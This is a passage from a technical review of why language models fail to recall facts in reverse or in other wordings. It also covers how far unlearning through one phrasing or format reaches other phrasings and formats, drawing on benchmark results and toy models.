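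Real models don't have a separate weight for every pair of tokens. They represent tokens as vectors, so training on one pair can affect others. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analyze a version with random vectors, and they include every other pair in the training data in both orders. If L is the training loss and L′ the loss on the one reverse statement left out, then with high probability

L′(now) ÷ L′(start) ≥ (L(now) ÷ L(start))^ε

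Here ε can be arbitrarily small if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, training could cut the loss in the trained direction to a thousandth of its starting value, and the loss in the reverse direction would still be at least 93 percent of its starting value. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so training on one pair has little effect on another. This would explain why presenting some facts in both orders, as Berglund and colleagues did, did not help models reverse the rest.

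Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a single-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They also show that after such a model learns that A implies B and that B implies C, it struggles to conclude that A implies C without writing down B. Indirect questions, like what Reid Perry's father does for a living, pose the same difficulty.

These proofs concern tiny models under simplifying assumptions, and a deep network might in principle learn a general rule for reversing facts. But the experiments give little sign that ordinary training produces such a rule.

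### Training on the reverse direction

If the model never has to predict A from B, an obvious remedy is to train it to do so. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order. The most successful versions kept the words within names, or within short random stretches of text, in their original order. For example, "Cruise was born … to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes text that starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "born was Cruise". The reversed text is rather like a second language to the model, and what the model learns from it carries over to normal sentences.

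On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, reverse training that kept names intact raised accuracy from zero to 99.0 percent when the model had to give a person's full name from all six attributes. Accuracy was 87.8 percent with three attributes and still zero with the birth date alone. The name comes last in a reversed biography, so the model ties it to the combination of attributes before it, just as earlier models did with the employer.

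The order of words within the name also mattered. The model that gave the full name almost every time was right only 0.3 percent of the time when asked for the last name alone. When every word was reversed, including those within names, the model was right 99.3 percent of the time for last names and 0 percent for full names. Each model could reliably produce only the form of the name that began with the word it had learned to predict first.

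Reverse training helped less with real text. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name a celebrity given the name of a parent, allowing ten attempts. Models trained the ordinary way succeeded 3.9 percent of the time, and reverse-trained models 10.4 percent, with the same amount of computation.

Another way to train on both directions is to change what the model predicts. A masked diffusion model learns by filling in randomly hidden words, using the text on both sides of each gap. It writes by starting from fully masked text and filling it in step by step. Training on "A is B" sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models and three next-token models on facts stated in only one direction. The table shows their results on T-REx, a collection of real-world relations.

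| Model | Type | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream, 7 billion | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Next-token | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Next-token | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | Next-token | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Dream started out as a next-token model before its developers converted it, which may be why it reverses facts less well than LLaDA.

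Hiding A is only part of the explanation, because it teaches the model to fill a gap before B ("___ is B"), while a reverse question has the gap after B. Jeon and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, B's support for A is the product α·Θ(B,A) in the notation above. The factor α is the attention from the gap to B, which depends on their positions. The weight Θ(B,A) is the same wherever the two words stand, so training on one arrangement strengthens a weight that the other also uses.

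One experiment compared three ways for one-layer models to keep track of word positions. On sequences of ten tokens, the model that mixed position information into the stored content got only 11.5 percent of reverse answers right. The two models that let position affect only attention got 43.1 and 99.8 percent right. All three had learned the forward direction almost perfectly.

### Two directions, two entries

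A model that answers in both directions might store the fact in a form that has no direction, or it might have learned each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence of either possibility.

They compared two kinds of training that hide words. One used BERT, which fills in gaps. The other used Gemma 3, an ordinary next-token model, trained on a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4 percent of reverse questions correctly and Gemma 45.0 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li had ruled out BERT-type models as a remedy because they did poorly on forward questions about the biographies. One-sentence facts about celebrities contain few other details for such a model to rely on, which may be why BERT did much better here.

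Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the part that a reverse question asks for. Reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could make this change. To answer reverse questions, a model must therefore have been trained to predict A from B, and seeing text on both sides of a gap is not enough.

They also compared the models' internal activations just before the answer in each direction. If a fact had a single entry, the activations for its two directions should be more alike than those for two unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A simple classifier also could not find a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. The difference between a fact and its reverse looked like the difference between two unrelated facts in the next-token model with blanks, and like the difference between two facts about the same entity in the gap-filling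 model.

This part of the evidence is less conclusive than the test with A always visible. At the points compared, the model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so we would expect some distance however the fact is stored. The classifier could also detect only linear relationships, so it might have missed a more complicated link. Still, the simple model predicts two entries, because Θ(A,B) and Θ(B,A) are separate weights and hiding words at random trains both. The shared weight that Jeon and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, because it is used for two ways of asking for A from B. If facts do have two entries, unlearning could weaken one and leave the other intact.

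### Reversal without reversed facts

The remedies so far all make the model predict A from B. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found one that instead adds statements that are true of anyone, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which weights the model learns.

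Ma and colleagues study a one-layer transformer whose weights are the product of two matrices. Among all the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent on this model tends toward those with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be smaller for simpler patterns. In a simplified example with one couple, let the weight from Alice to Bob be 1, because the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, and let x be the weight from Bob to Alice.

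- If the weights from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob are 0, the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|. It is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse direction.
- If the added statements push those two weights to 1 as well, the norm is √(x² − 2x + 5) for any x up to 1. It falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1 and rises again after that, so the reverse weight grows although no training example asked for it.

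Zhu and colleagues assume that the weights can change independently, so their argument doesn't apply here. Ma and colleagues also make a strong assumption in their proof, that the model already represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of".

Ma and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. With forward facts alone, the model answered none of the reverse questions correctly. With the extra statements, it answered about 50 percent correctly, and a test with parents and children gave similar results. The wording of the extra statements mattered. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in the Llama model, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did, especially when the forward facts appeared six times as often. The model also tended to take a shortcut and answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

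Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was close to 100 percent when the "names" were numbers that fit into a single token, but about 10 percent when they were three tokens long. Most real names are longer than one token, so the method is far from a general solution. Still, it shows that next-token training can teach a model to recall a fact in reverse without training on it in that direction, which Allen-Zhu and Li had thought impossible.

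### Do large models still have the problem?

The reversal curse now has a fairly small effect on facts that are well documented on the web. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study first checked whether a model could complete the original passage, which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do for 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When a model succeeded, which showed that it held the fact, the study asked about that fact in both directions. A direct question asked for the item that comes second in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asked for the one that comes first.

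When it could not reason before answering, GPT-5 got 82.9 percent of the direct questions and 74 percent of the reverse ones right. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen GPT-4 use reasoning to avoid recalling Bible verses backwards. When asked for the verse before a given one, it could write down the given verse's number, subtract one and recall the text for the new number. Without such a workaround, GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 percent of the time but the preceding one only 0.8 percent of the time.

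Reverse multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it. But the models may have checked each option in the forward direction, as Lin and colleagues' models seem to have done.

For these models and facts, direction mattered, but rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, presumably because the web states most of what is on Wikipedia in many different ways. The web probably also often states a fact in both orders, which would explain why the remaining gap between directions is so much smaller than in the experiments with invented celebrities.

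GPT-5 is no longer the newest model, so the gap may have narrowed further. But better scores on Wikipedia facts don't mean that models have learned to reverse what they read. When Jeon and colleagues taught Qwen 3.5, a recent reasoning model, new facts in one direction, it answered between 0 and 3 percent of the reverse questions. If a model has seen invented facts in only one order, its failure to answer reverse questions after unlearning may not be evidence that the facts were removed, because it couldn't answer those questions before unlearning either. This is less of a problem with well-known real facts, since the model could usually answer reverse questions about them before unlearning.

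## What would symmetry between learning and unlearning predict?

A model that has learned a fact from one wording often can't recall it when asked in another. If unlearning mirrored learning, removing the fact through one wording might likewise leave it retrievable through others. That would be a problem if many wordings elicited the fact, but if only one did, unlearning that one would be enough.

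Symmetry between learning and unlearning can concern updates, breadth or goals. Symmetry of updates means that an unlearning step on a text changes the answer to every other prompt by as much as a learning step would, in the opposite direction. Symmetry of breadth means that the forget set needs as many wordings, formats and directions as the training data had. Symmetry of goals means that removal succeeds under the same conditions as learning. A short calculation shows why symmetry of updates holds for small steps. Only experiments can show how broad a forget set must be.

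### One step in each direction

Let x be a training text, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and let x′ be another route to the fact, such as the question "Who is Reid Perry's father?" with its answer. The gradient g(x) is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss on x rises as that weight increases. A learning step subtracts η·g(x) from the weights, where the learning rate η is a small number. Gradient ascent adds η·g(x) instead. To estimate the effect on x′, we multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which that weight affects the loss on x′, and add up the results:

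- learning on x changes the loss on x′ by about −η g(x)·g(x′);
- gradient ascent on x changes it by about +η g(x)·g(x′).

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g(x) = (3, 1), g(x′) = (2, −1) and η = 0.01. The product g(x)·g(x′) is 3·2 + 1·(−1) = 5, so learning x lowers the loss on x′ by about 0.05, and ascent on x raises it by about the same amount. The loss on x itself changes by twice as much. A third text with gradient (−1, 3) has a product of zero with g(x), so neither kind of step changes its loss. The single-token model of the reversal curse is an example, because "A is B" and "B is A" depend on different weights.

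The error in this estimate is proportional to η² and has the same sign for learning and unlearning, so the effects of larger steps are not exact opposites. The calculation also assumes that both steps start from the same weights, but in practice learning starts from a model that lacks the fact and unlearning starts from one that has it. The result also applies to NPO on a single example, because NPO only rescales the gradient-ascent update. It doesn't apply to refusal training or RMU, which train the model toward a new target.

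In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive the same kind of relation for the log probabilities of a language model's answers. To test it, they fine-tuned small models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked other answers that were not in the training data. At first, learning an answer also slightly raised the probability of its rewordings. Later the rewordings became less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one and the trained answer took a growing share.

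They then used DPO, which pushes the probability of a rejected answer down and that of a preferred one up. Rewordings of the rejected answers also became less likely, though more slowly than the rejected answers themselves. This alone is weak evidence, since nearly every answer they tracked lost probability at this stage. But although the training data contained no rewordings of either kind, those of rejected answers fell faster than those of preferred ones, as we would expect if a downward push spreads to similar texts.

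Texts with similar gradients need not have similar meanings. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all answers written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their content differed. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) found that a related gradient-based measure of one text's effect on another dropped when the order of the key phrases was reversed. Unlearning a forget set could therefore affect unrelated texts in the same style, yet miss the same fact stated in a different order.

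The same product also predicts over-forgetting when x′ is a text the model should retain. Wang and colleagues computed it at each step as they used gradient ascent to remove invented authors from a Llama 2 model. Over the whole run, the harm to retained material was similar in size to the effect on the forget set, although the latter could be larger in roughly the first third of the steps.

Even a perfect reversal of the updates may not produce the retrained reference. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, note that the retained data may support some of the same predictions as the forget set. A retrained model would still make those predictions, but gradient ascent on the forget set works to make them less likely. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, they prove that combining this ascent with ordinary training on the retain set can leave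 the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

### Symmetric updates, incomplete removal

An invented toy model can show why symmetric updates don't guarantee complete removal. Each phrasing i of a fact has a score zᵢ = s + pᵢ, and a higher score means the model is more likely to answer correctly. All phrasings share the weight s, while pᵢ affects only phrasing i. All weights start at 0, which represents not knowing the fact.

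Training on phrasing 1 raises s and p₁ equally, because they have the same effect on z₁. When z₁ reaches 4, both weights are at 2, and every other phrasing has a score of 2 without being trained on. Unlearning phrasing 1 until its score is back to 0 takes 2 off each weight. The other phrasings then also return to 0, so unlearning one phrasing is enough for complete removal.

Now suppose training uses phrasings 1 and 2 together until both score 4. Both raise s, so s grows twice as fast as p₁ and p₂ and ends at 8/3, while p₁ and p₂ each end at 4/3. Unlearning only phrasing 1 subtracts 2 from both s and p₁, as before. Phrasing 1 then scores 0, but phrasing 2 still scores 2, and a phrasing that was never in the training data scores 2/3. The updates are exactly symmetric, but the forget set is narrower than the training data, so part of the fact remains.

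After training on nine phrasings, s is 3.6 and each p is only 0.4, so nearly all of the knowledge is in the shared weight. Even so, bringing phrasing 1 to 0 takes only 2 off s, which leaves untrained phrasings at 1.6. The other half of the change goes into p₁, which falls to −1.6 and cancels the shared knowledge for that phrasing alone. Unlearning three of the nine phrasings together leaves the other six at 1 and untrained ones at 0.6. Only unlearning all nine together brings every score back to 0.

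Unlearning one phrasing more strongly is a poor substitute for unlearning more phrasings. In the example with two phrasings, unlearning phrasing 1 alone brings phrasing 2 to 0 only when phrasing 1 has fallen to −4, far below the score of a model that never learned the fact. A forget set that rewords the training text can instead leave the original phrasing mostly intact. If the model learned only phrasing 1 and the forget set contains only phrasing 2, bringing phrasing 2 to 0 leaves phrasing 1 at 3 out of 4.

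The order of training matters too. If the model learns phrasing 1 to a score of 4 and then phrasing 2 to 4, phrasing 1 ends up at 5, because training on phrasing 2 also raises s. Unlearning phrasing 1 then leaves phrasing 2 at 1.5, while unlearning phrasing 2 instead leaves phrasing 1 at 3.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found a stronger effect of order in a real model. They used 40 unsafe requests, each with one refusal and two differently worded harmful answers. They trained six copies of a Llama model with 3 billion weights on these answers, each in a different order, then applied gradient ascent to one of the harmful wordings. In four copies, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both harmful wordings became less likely and ended up less likely than the refusal. The experiment tested the wording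 of harmful answers, so its results may not carry over to facts.

Yu and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that gradient ascent magnifies differences between two models caused by the order of training. If a difference grows by 10 percent per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Ordinary training on the same examples would shrink the difference, and at 10 percent per step, about half a percent would remain after 50 steps. After enough steps of ascent, at most one of the models can be close to the retrained reference. The proof covers unlearning that uses only the forget set.

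The toy model is also too simple in that weights halfway between its original and unlearned states give scores exactly halfway between. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tested such intermediate weights in real models and found that forgetting hardly appeared until the weights had moved a certain distance. The models stopped reproducing the target text before broader tests of their output showed forgetting. A test that compares only wording could therefore make removal look complete when it isn't.

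### Separate storage or storage on the name

In the toy model, the shared weight has as much influence on each score as the specific one, but real phrasings might share almost nothing or almost everything. The table shows what happens when the model learns phrasings 1 and 2 to a score of 4 and then unlearns phrasing 1 to 0. "None" means only the specific weights exist, and "complete" means only the shared weight does.

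| Overlap between phrasings | Phrasing 3 after learning | Phrasing 2 after unlearning | Phrasing 3 after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Half | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Complete | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two extremes correspond to different views of how models store facts. If a model stores a fact separately for each phrasing, unlearning must remove every phrasing it learned. If it stores the fact with the person's name, as Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggested for models trained on varied biographies, unlearning one phrasing may prevent recall from any prompt that gives the name. It would not necessarily prevent recall when the name is the answer, as in the question of who Richard Perry's child is.

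An experiment can distinguish these views by varying the wording in both teaching and unlearning. Wu and colleagues teach facts in one wording or several, then unlearn them with either the training sentences or new wordings. If each wording is stored separately, facts taught in several wordings should be harder to remove, and unlearning with new wordings should remove little. If the fact is stored on the name, facts taught in several wordings should be no harder to remove, and one new wording should work almost as well as several.

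Experimenters should test only ways of asking for the fact that worked before unlearning, and should check that the model still answers similar questions about other people. If unlearning has damaged the model in general, all phrasings of the target fact will fail together, which could be mistaken for evidence that the fact was stored on the person's name.

Studies that look inside pretrained models provide some evidence for each view. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons (individual units) that contribute most to a model's answer to a fill-in-the-blank question, then reworded the question and searched again. For 77 percent of the facts they tested in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, all three search methods located mostly different neurons for different wordings. On average, only about 3 percent of the neurons located for such a fact appeared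 for more than one wording.

They then erased the neurons they had found for one wording and scored the results from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Removal on the original wording | Removal on rewordings | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar neurons across wordings | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Different neurons across wordings | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
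| Different neurons across wordings | All wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For facts with similar neurons across wordings, the erasure worked as well on rewordings as on the original question. For the other facts, it had little effect on rewordings. Erasing the neurons for all wordings worked on the rewordings too, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text.

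This supports the idea that most facts are stored separately, but the low scores on the original wording suggest that the method found only part of what the model uses to answer. Setting neurons to zero also differs from unlearning by gradient steps, which can change all the weights.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer evidence for a shared store. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about which sport an athlete plays. They used probes to find the layers where information about the sport first becomes readable from the athlete's name, then trained only those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Although the training used a single sentence format, the change held up better in multiple-choice questions than when they retrained the whole model or the parts with the greatest direct effect on the output.

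If each format had its own store, the choice of layers should not have made this difference. But Guo and colleagues also found that the other methods mainly changed the later parts of the model, which turn a retrieved fact into an answer. In the toy model with nine phrasings, too, a fact can be in shared storage while unlearning mostly blocks one way of getting it out. When a fact is stored on the name, unlearning through one phrasing can therefore remove it, but is not guaranteed to.

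The two studies may also have measured different stages of recall. A model could retrieve the sport from the athlete's name in its earlier layers, then use different neurons to express it in each wording. Chen and colleagues' search might pick up many of the neurons used for expression, so a fact could be stored in one place and still seem to be in several.

### One open route is enough

Learning and unlearning have different goals, however the model stores a fact. A person can get the fact out of the model if even one way of retrieving it works, so unlearning must block all of them.

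Suppose that after unlearning, each of 20 routes still gives the right answer with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. Averaged over the routes, removal would succeed 95 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one route still works would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Lowering that chance to 5 percent would require each route to give the right answer only about 0.26 percent of the time.

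The 64 percent figure assumes that the 20 routes leak independently. If they all depended on one shared store and always leaked together or not at all, the chance of a leak would stay at 5 percent. With partly separate storage, it would normally lie between 5 and 64 percent. Separate storage thus makes removal harder in two ways, because unlearning spreads less from one phrasing to another and each remaining phrasing gives a questioner another independent chance to recover the fact.

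A leak is also less useful if the questioner can't recognize it. Someone who asks for a stranger's birth date in 20 ways and gets 20 different dates has learned little, even if one is right. If the answer is easy to check, as with a password or a piece of code, one correct answer is enough.

Some removal requests can be met without closing every route to the information. A publisher who objects that a model recites its books may be satisfied once the model no longer reproduces the text, even if it can still summarize the plot. Learning can also require many open routes, as when a developer wants a model to answer reliably however a user phrases a question. The difference between learning and unlearning is greatest for private or dangerous information, because a single answer can do the harm.

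## How far does unlearning in one format reach into others?

After unlearning, a model may no longer answer when asked what year Stephen King was born, yet still complete a sentence with the year or pick 1947 from a list. Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias. Unlearning works best in the format of the examples used for unlearning, and the knowledge stays partly available in other formats.

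They built a benchmark called ORT, for "out-of-distribution robustness testing", to measure the bias. Its 200 targets are the famous people in *RWKU* (2024), an earlier unlearning benchmark. Models had already learned about these people in pretraining, so the experimenters didn't have to teach them any facts. They unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over the first 100 people. They used running text about the person for gradient ascent and NPO, and question-answer pairs for refusal training and DPO. Each method had more than 300 examples per person, so each forget set contained many wordings but only one format.

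ORT tests four formats. Plain questions and spelled-out answers cover the same facts, but in the spelled-out format the model must answer one character at a time, so it has to use different tokens from those in the training text. Fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice also share a set of facts. The score is the probability of the right answer, and the table shows how much it changed, relative to the model before unlearning, for the target person and for material the model should have retained.

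| Model and method | Question (target / retained) | Fill-in-the-blank (target / retained) | Multiple choice (target / retained) | Spelled-out answer (target / retained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | −42.5% / −8.4% | −49.0% / −21.0% | −20.0% / −8.4% | −14.6% / −4.2% |
| Llama 3, NPO | −46.8% / −6.4% | −53.4% / −21.3% | −19.6% / −6.9% | −17.3% / −5.3% |
| Llama 3, refusal training | −58.1% / −48.1% | −34.0% / −29.1% | −5.7% / −5.3% | −19.2% / −13.9% |
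| Llama 3, DPO | −48.9% / −33.0% | −27.3% / −20.4% | −4.5% / −1.2% | −11.6% / −6.1% |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | −42.5% / −16.1% | −41.2% / −16.0% | −3.0% / −1.2% | −54.8% / −41.5% |
| Mistral, NPO | −53.1% / −27.4% | −55.2% / −31.6% | −3.5% / −0.8% | −79.5% / −71.6% |
| Mistral, refusal training | −33.1% / −13.5% | −24.5% / −35.4% | −11.4% / −12.2% | +3.2% / +7.4% |
| Mistral, DPO | −36.2% / −15.8% | −38.1% / −29.1% | −10.8% / −11.0% | −51.4% / −45.4% |

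### How the knowledge gets through

Ye and colleagues distinguish two patterns of failure. In one, "cross-task transfer failure", unlearning has less effect as the test format moves further from the training format. The clearest case is refusal training on Llama 3, where performance fell by 58 percent on questions, 34 percent on fill-in-the-blank and under 6 percent on multiple choice.

"Unseen token generalization failure" affects methods that train on running text. Gradient ascent on Llama 3 cut the right answer's probability by 49 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20 percent on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. According to Ye and colleagues, training made "1947" less likely in texts about King, but not the letter "A". The model can therefore still use the year to choose the letter.

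The refusal figures look much weaker alongside the results for retained material. Llama 3 became 58 percent less likely to answer questions about the target, but also 48 percent less likely to answer questions it should still have answered, so it had mostly learned to refuse questions. On Mistral, refusal training hurt retained fill-in-the-blank answers more than the target ones. The general benchmarks fit this reading, since refusal training and DPO barely affected scores on two multiple-choice exams but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, which asks for free answers. The steep drop from questions to multiple choice is therefore better evidence of how far a habit of refusing spreads than of where the model keeps its facts.

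Gradient ascent and NPO were much more selective on Llama 3, but their large effect on spelled-out answers in Mistral came mostly from damage to the model's general ability to spell.

The percentages also don't account for guessing, which would score about 25 percent on multiple choice if there are four options. Llama 3 started at 71.5 percent, so complete forgetting would be a relative fall of 65 percent. Gradient ascent produced 31 percent of that fall and refusal training 9 percent. The gap between formats is therefore smaller than it looks, but it still exists.

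### Closing multiple choice by damaging the model

Unlearning on ordinary prose can also lower a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions if it is disruptive enough. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They ran the unlearning on Llama 3 with biosecurity texts and never with the questions. Two of the methods, NPO and RMU, lowered its accuracy to 28 and 27 percent, close to guessing.

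NPO and RMU reached this result differently. NPO lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similar values. Asked to write out its answer to one of the questions, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string. RMU kept the scores closer to their original values but changed which option scored highest. The RMU model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 60 percent, compared with 46 percent for the NPO model.

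Fan and colleagues also checked how often free answers contained the right information. The original model's answers did 70 percent of the time, and 16 percent still did after RMU. With RMU, removal therefore looked more complete in multiple choice than in free answers, the opposite of the ORT result for refusal training. The comparison is loose because WMDP covers a whole field of knowledge and ORT covers one person at a time, but it shows that the knowledge left after unlearning isn't always most accessible through multiple choice.

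Multiple choice covers more than one format. An evaluator can compare the probabilities of the answer letters or those of the answer texts, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that which one is used can change the conclusion. In its experiments, a little further training restored an unlearned model's original accuracy when the evaluation compared letters, but not when it compared answer texts.

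### New wording within the same formats

ORT changes the format and the wording together, so part of the leak might come from the wording alone. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* makes it possible to check the effect of wording separately. It has up to eight questions per claim, spread over multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank, and questions about whether a given reason explains a given assertion. It splits the questions into two sets, dividing each format equally between them, so that the sets differ only in wording.

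Rewording claims was enough to avoid nearly all of the effect of unlearning in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Unlearning one set of computer science claims with GradDiff lowered accuracy from 94 to 56 percent on that set, but only from 89 to 87 percent on a second set that was worded differently. Unlearning the second set instead lowered accuracy to 54 percent on that set and 92 percent on the first.

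The true/false results may not show forgetting, though. In a version of the experiment that trained only small additions to the weights, the model got 68 of 101 questions wrong in the set it had unlearned, which is worse than guessing, and none of the 101 in the other set. In the paper's worked example, one true/false question about the claim has the answer "true" and the other "false". If the two sets generally divide that way, a model that had only learned to answer "false" would fail one set and pass the other without having forgotten any claim. The other formats don't have this problem, and their errors were also concentrated in the set used for unlearning. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the error rate was 39 percent in that set and 17 percent in the other.

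Llama 3 behaved differently on medical claims. NPO with retain training lowered accuracy from 72 to 27 percent on the trained set and from 56 to 15 percent on the untrained set. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 65 to 47 percent, so broad unlearning again damaged the model's general performance. On the computer science claims, unlearning spilled over to the untrained questions more for claims from rarely cited papers in most combinations of method and forget set, perhaps because the model had learned those claims from fewer texts.

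### Changing who the model thinks of

Ye and colleagues' remedy, Rank-one Concept Redirection (ROCR), edits how the model recognizes a person rather than the answers it gives. For example, it can make the model treat "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump", so that the model retrieves facts about Trump whatever the format of the prompt.

ROCR's edit relies on earlier findings about how language models process names. In the early layers, information about the person collects at the last token of the name, and the model uses this information to retrieve facts. Part of each layer turns the incoming activation into a pattern k, then multiplies k by a matrix W and adds the result to the activation. ROCR changes W in three steps.

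1. It runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the pattern k and the activation h at the last token of the name.
2. It does the same for "Donald Trump" to get an activation h′. The layer's output for King must then change by r = h′ − h.
3. It adds a matrix Δ to W. Ye and colleagues' formula for it simplifies to

Δ = r (Pk)ᵀ ÷ (1 + kᵀPk)

Here P filters out the directions that patterns from ordinary text occupy, which Ye and colleagues estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. For any pattern k′, the edit changes the layer's output by

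Δk′ = r × kᵀPk′ ÷ (1 + kᵀPk)

Suppose kᵀPk is 9. King's pattern moves 90 percent of the way to Trump. If another author's pattern overlaps with King's so that kᵀPk′ is 0.5, that author's pattern moves 5 percent of the way. A pattern that lies entirely in the filtered directions doesn't change. The method needs no training and takes 21 seconds per person, while DPO took up to 40 minutes.

| Format | Llama 3, target | Llama 3, retained | Mistral, target | Mistral, retained |
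|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −71.5% | −3.5% | −59.0% | −7.2% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | −59.6% | −7.8% | −44.9% | −6.4% |
| Multiple choice | −24.5% | −3.1% | −18.7% | −1.9% |
| Spelled-out answer | −28.7% | −1.8% | −22.2% | +3.3% |

On Llama 3, ROCR removed more of the targeted knowledge than the other four methods in every format, with little harm to the knowledge meant to be retained. This is good evidence that different formats share an early step, recognizing the name. But the effect was still very uneven across formats, and on multiple choice ROCR lowered accuracy only about 38 percent of the way to chance. Perhaps the answer options provide another cue, since a title such as *Carrie* can trigger recall of King without his name.

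Editing early layers worked best, except for the very earliest, where the model may not yet have put the name together. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that changes to the layers that look up an athlete's sport held up better across formats. The choice of replacement mattered less. Famous people worked somewhat better as replacements than obscure ones, and even redirecting King to the video game Minecraft removed a good deal. Ye and colleagues also tried a vector that makes the model refuse. Much like refusal training, it worked best on questions and was less even across formats.

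ROCR removes everything the model would retrieve from the name, which is both its strength and its main drawback. When asked for King's first novel, the edited Llama 3 named *The Art of the Deal*, and it said that his family settled in Queens when he was 11. This counts as success on ORT because the benchmark's targets are whole people. If the request were only to remove the identity of Reid Perry's father, the same edit would also remove Reid's job, birthplace and everything else. ORT is unlikely to detect such a loss because it builds on RWKU, whose retain questions, according to *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), cover related people and things, not other facts about the same person.

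The edited model also makes confident false statements about King, for example that he was the 45th president, whereas a reference model retrained without the data about him would be ignorant of him. A private person who asked for removal might prefer the original facts to false ones. Like any edit that changes what the model recalls when given a name, this one may not affect reverse questions, which describe the person and ask for the name.

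### Skills forgotten through random answers

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) studied skills instead of facts in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, but they could compare unlearning with learning on the same examples, which ORT cannot do. They used about twenty standard tasks and gave every question two possible answers, one right and one wrong. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on up to 1,000 examples of a task with the right answers, then fine-tuned it further on the same examples with answers picked at random. A model that had lost the skill would get 50 percent of new examples right.

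The model's answers to the training examples became close to random in every task. On new examples, the results varied widely:

| Task | Accuracy on new examples after forgetting |
|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC Easy) | 86% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 76% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 69% |
| Hard school science questions (ARC Challenge) | 50% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 50% |
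| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 50% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50% |

Training stopped once accuracy on new examples dropped below 50 percent, which is why so many results are right at 50 percent. Unlearning was generally less effective on commonsense and science knowledge than on narrower language skills. One exception was MultiNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on it stayed at 79 percent.

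A task's difficulty did not predict how far forgetting spread to new examples, as the two sets of school science questions show. Forgetting spread more when the model had been less confident in the right answers and when its internal activations differed less from question to question. Both properties were weak predictors of the spread, and neither predicted which individual questions the model would forget.

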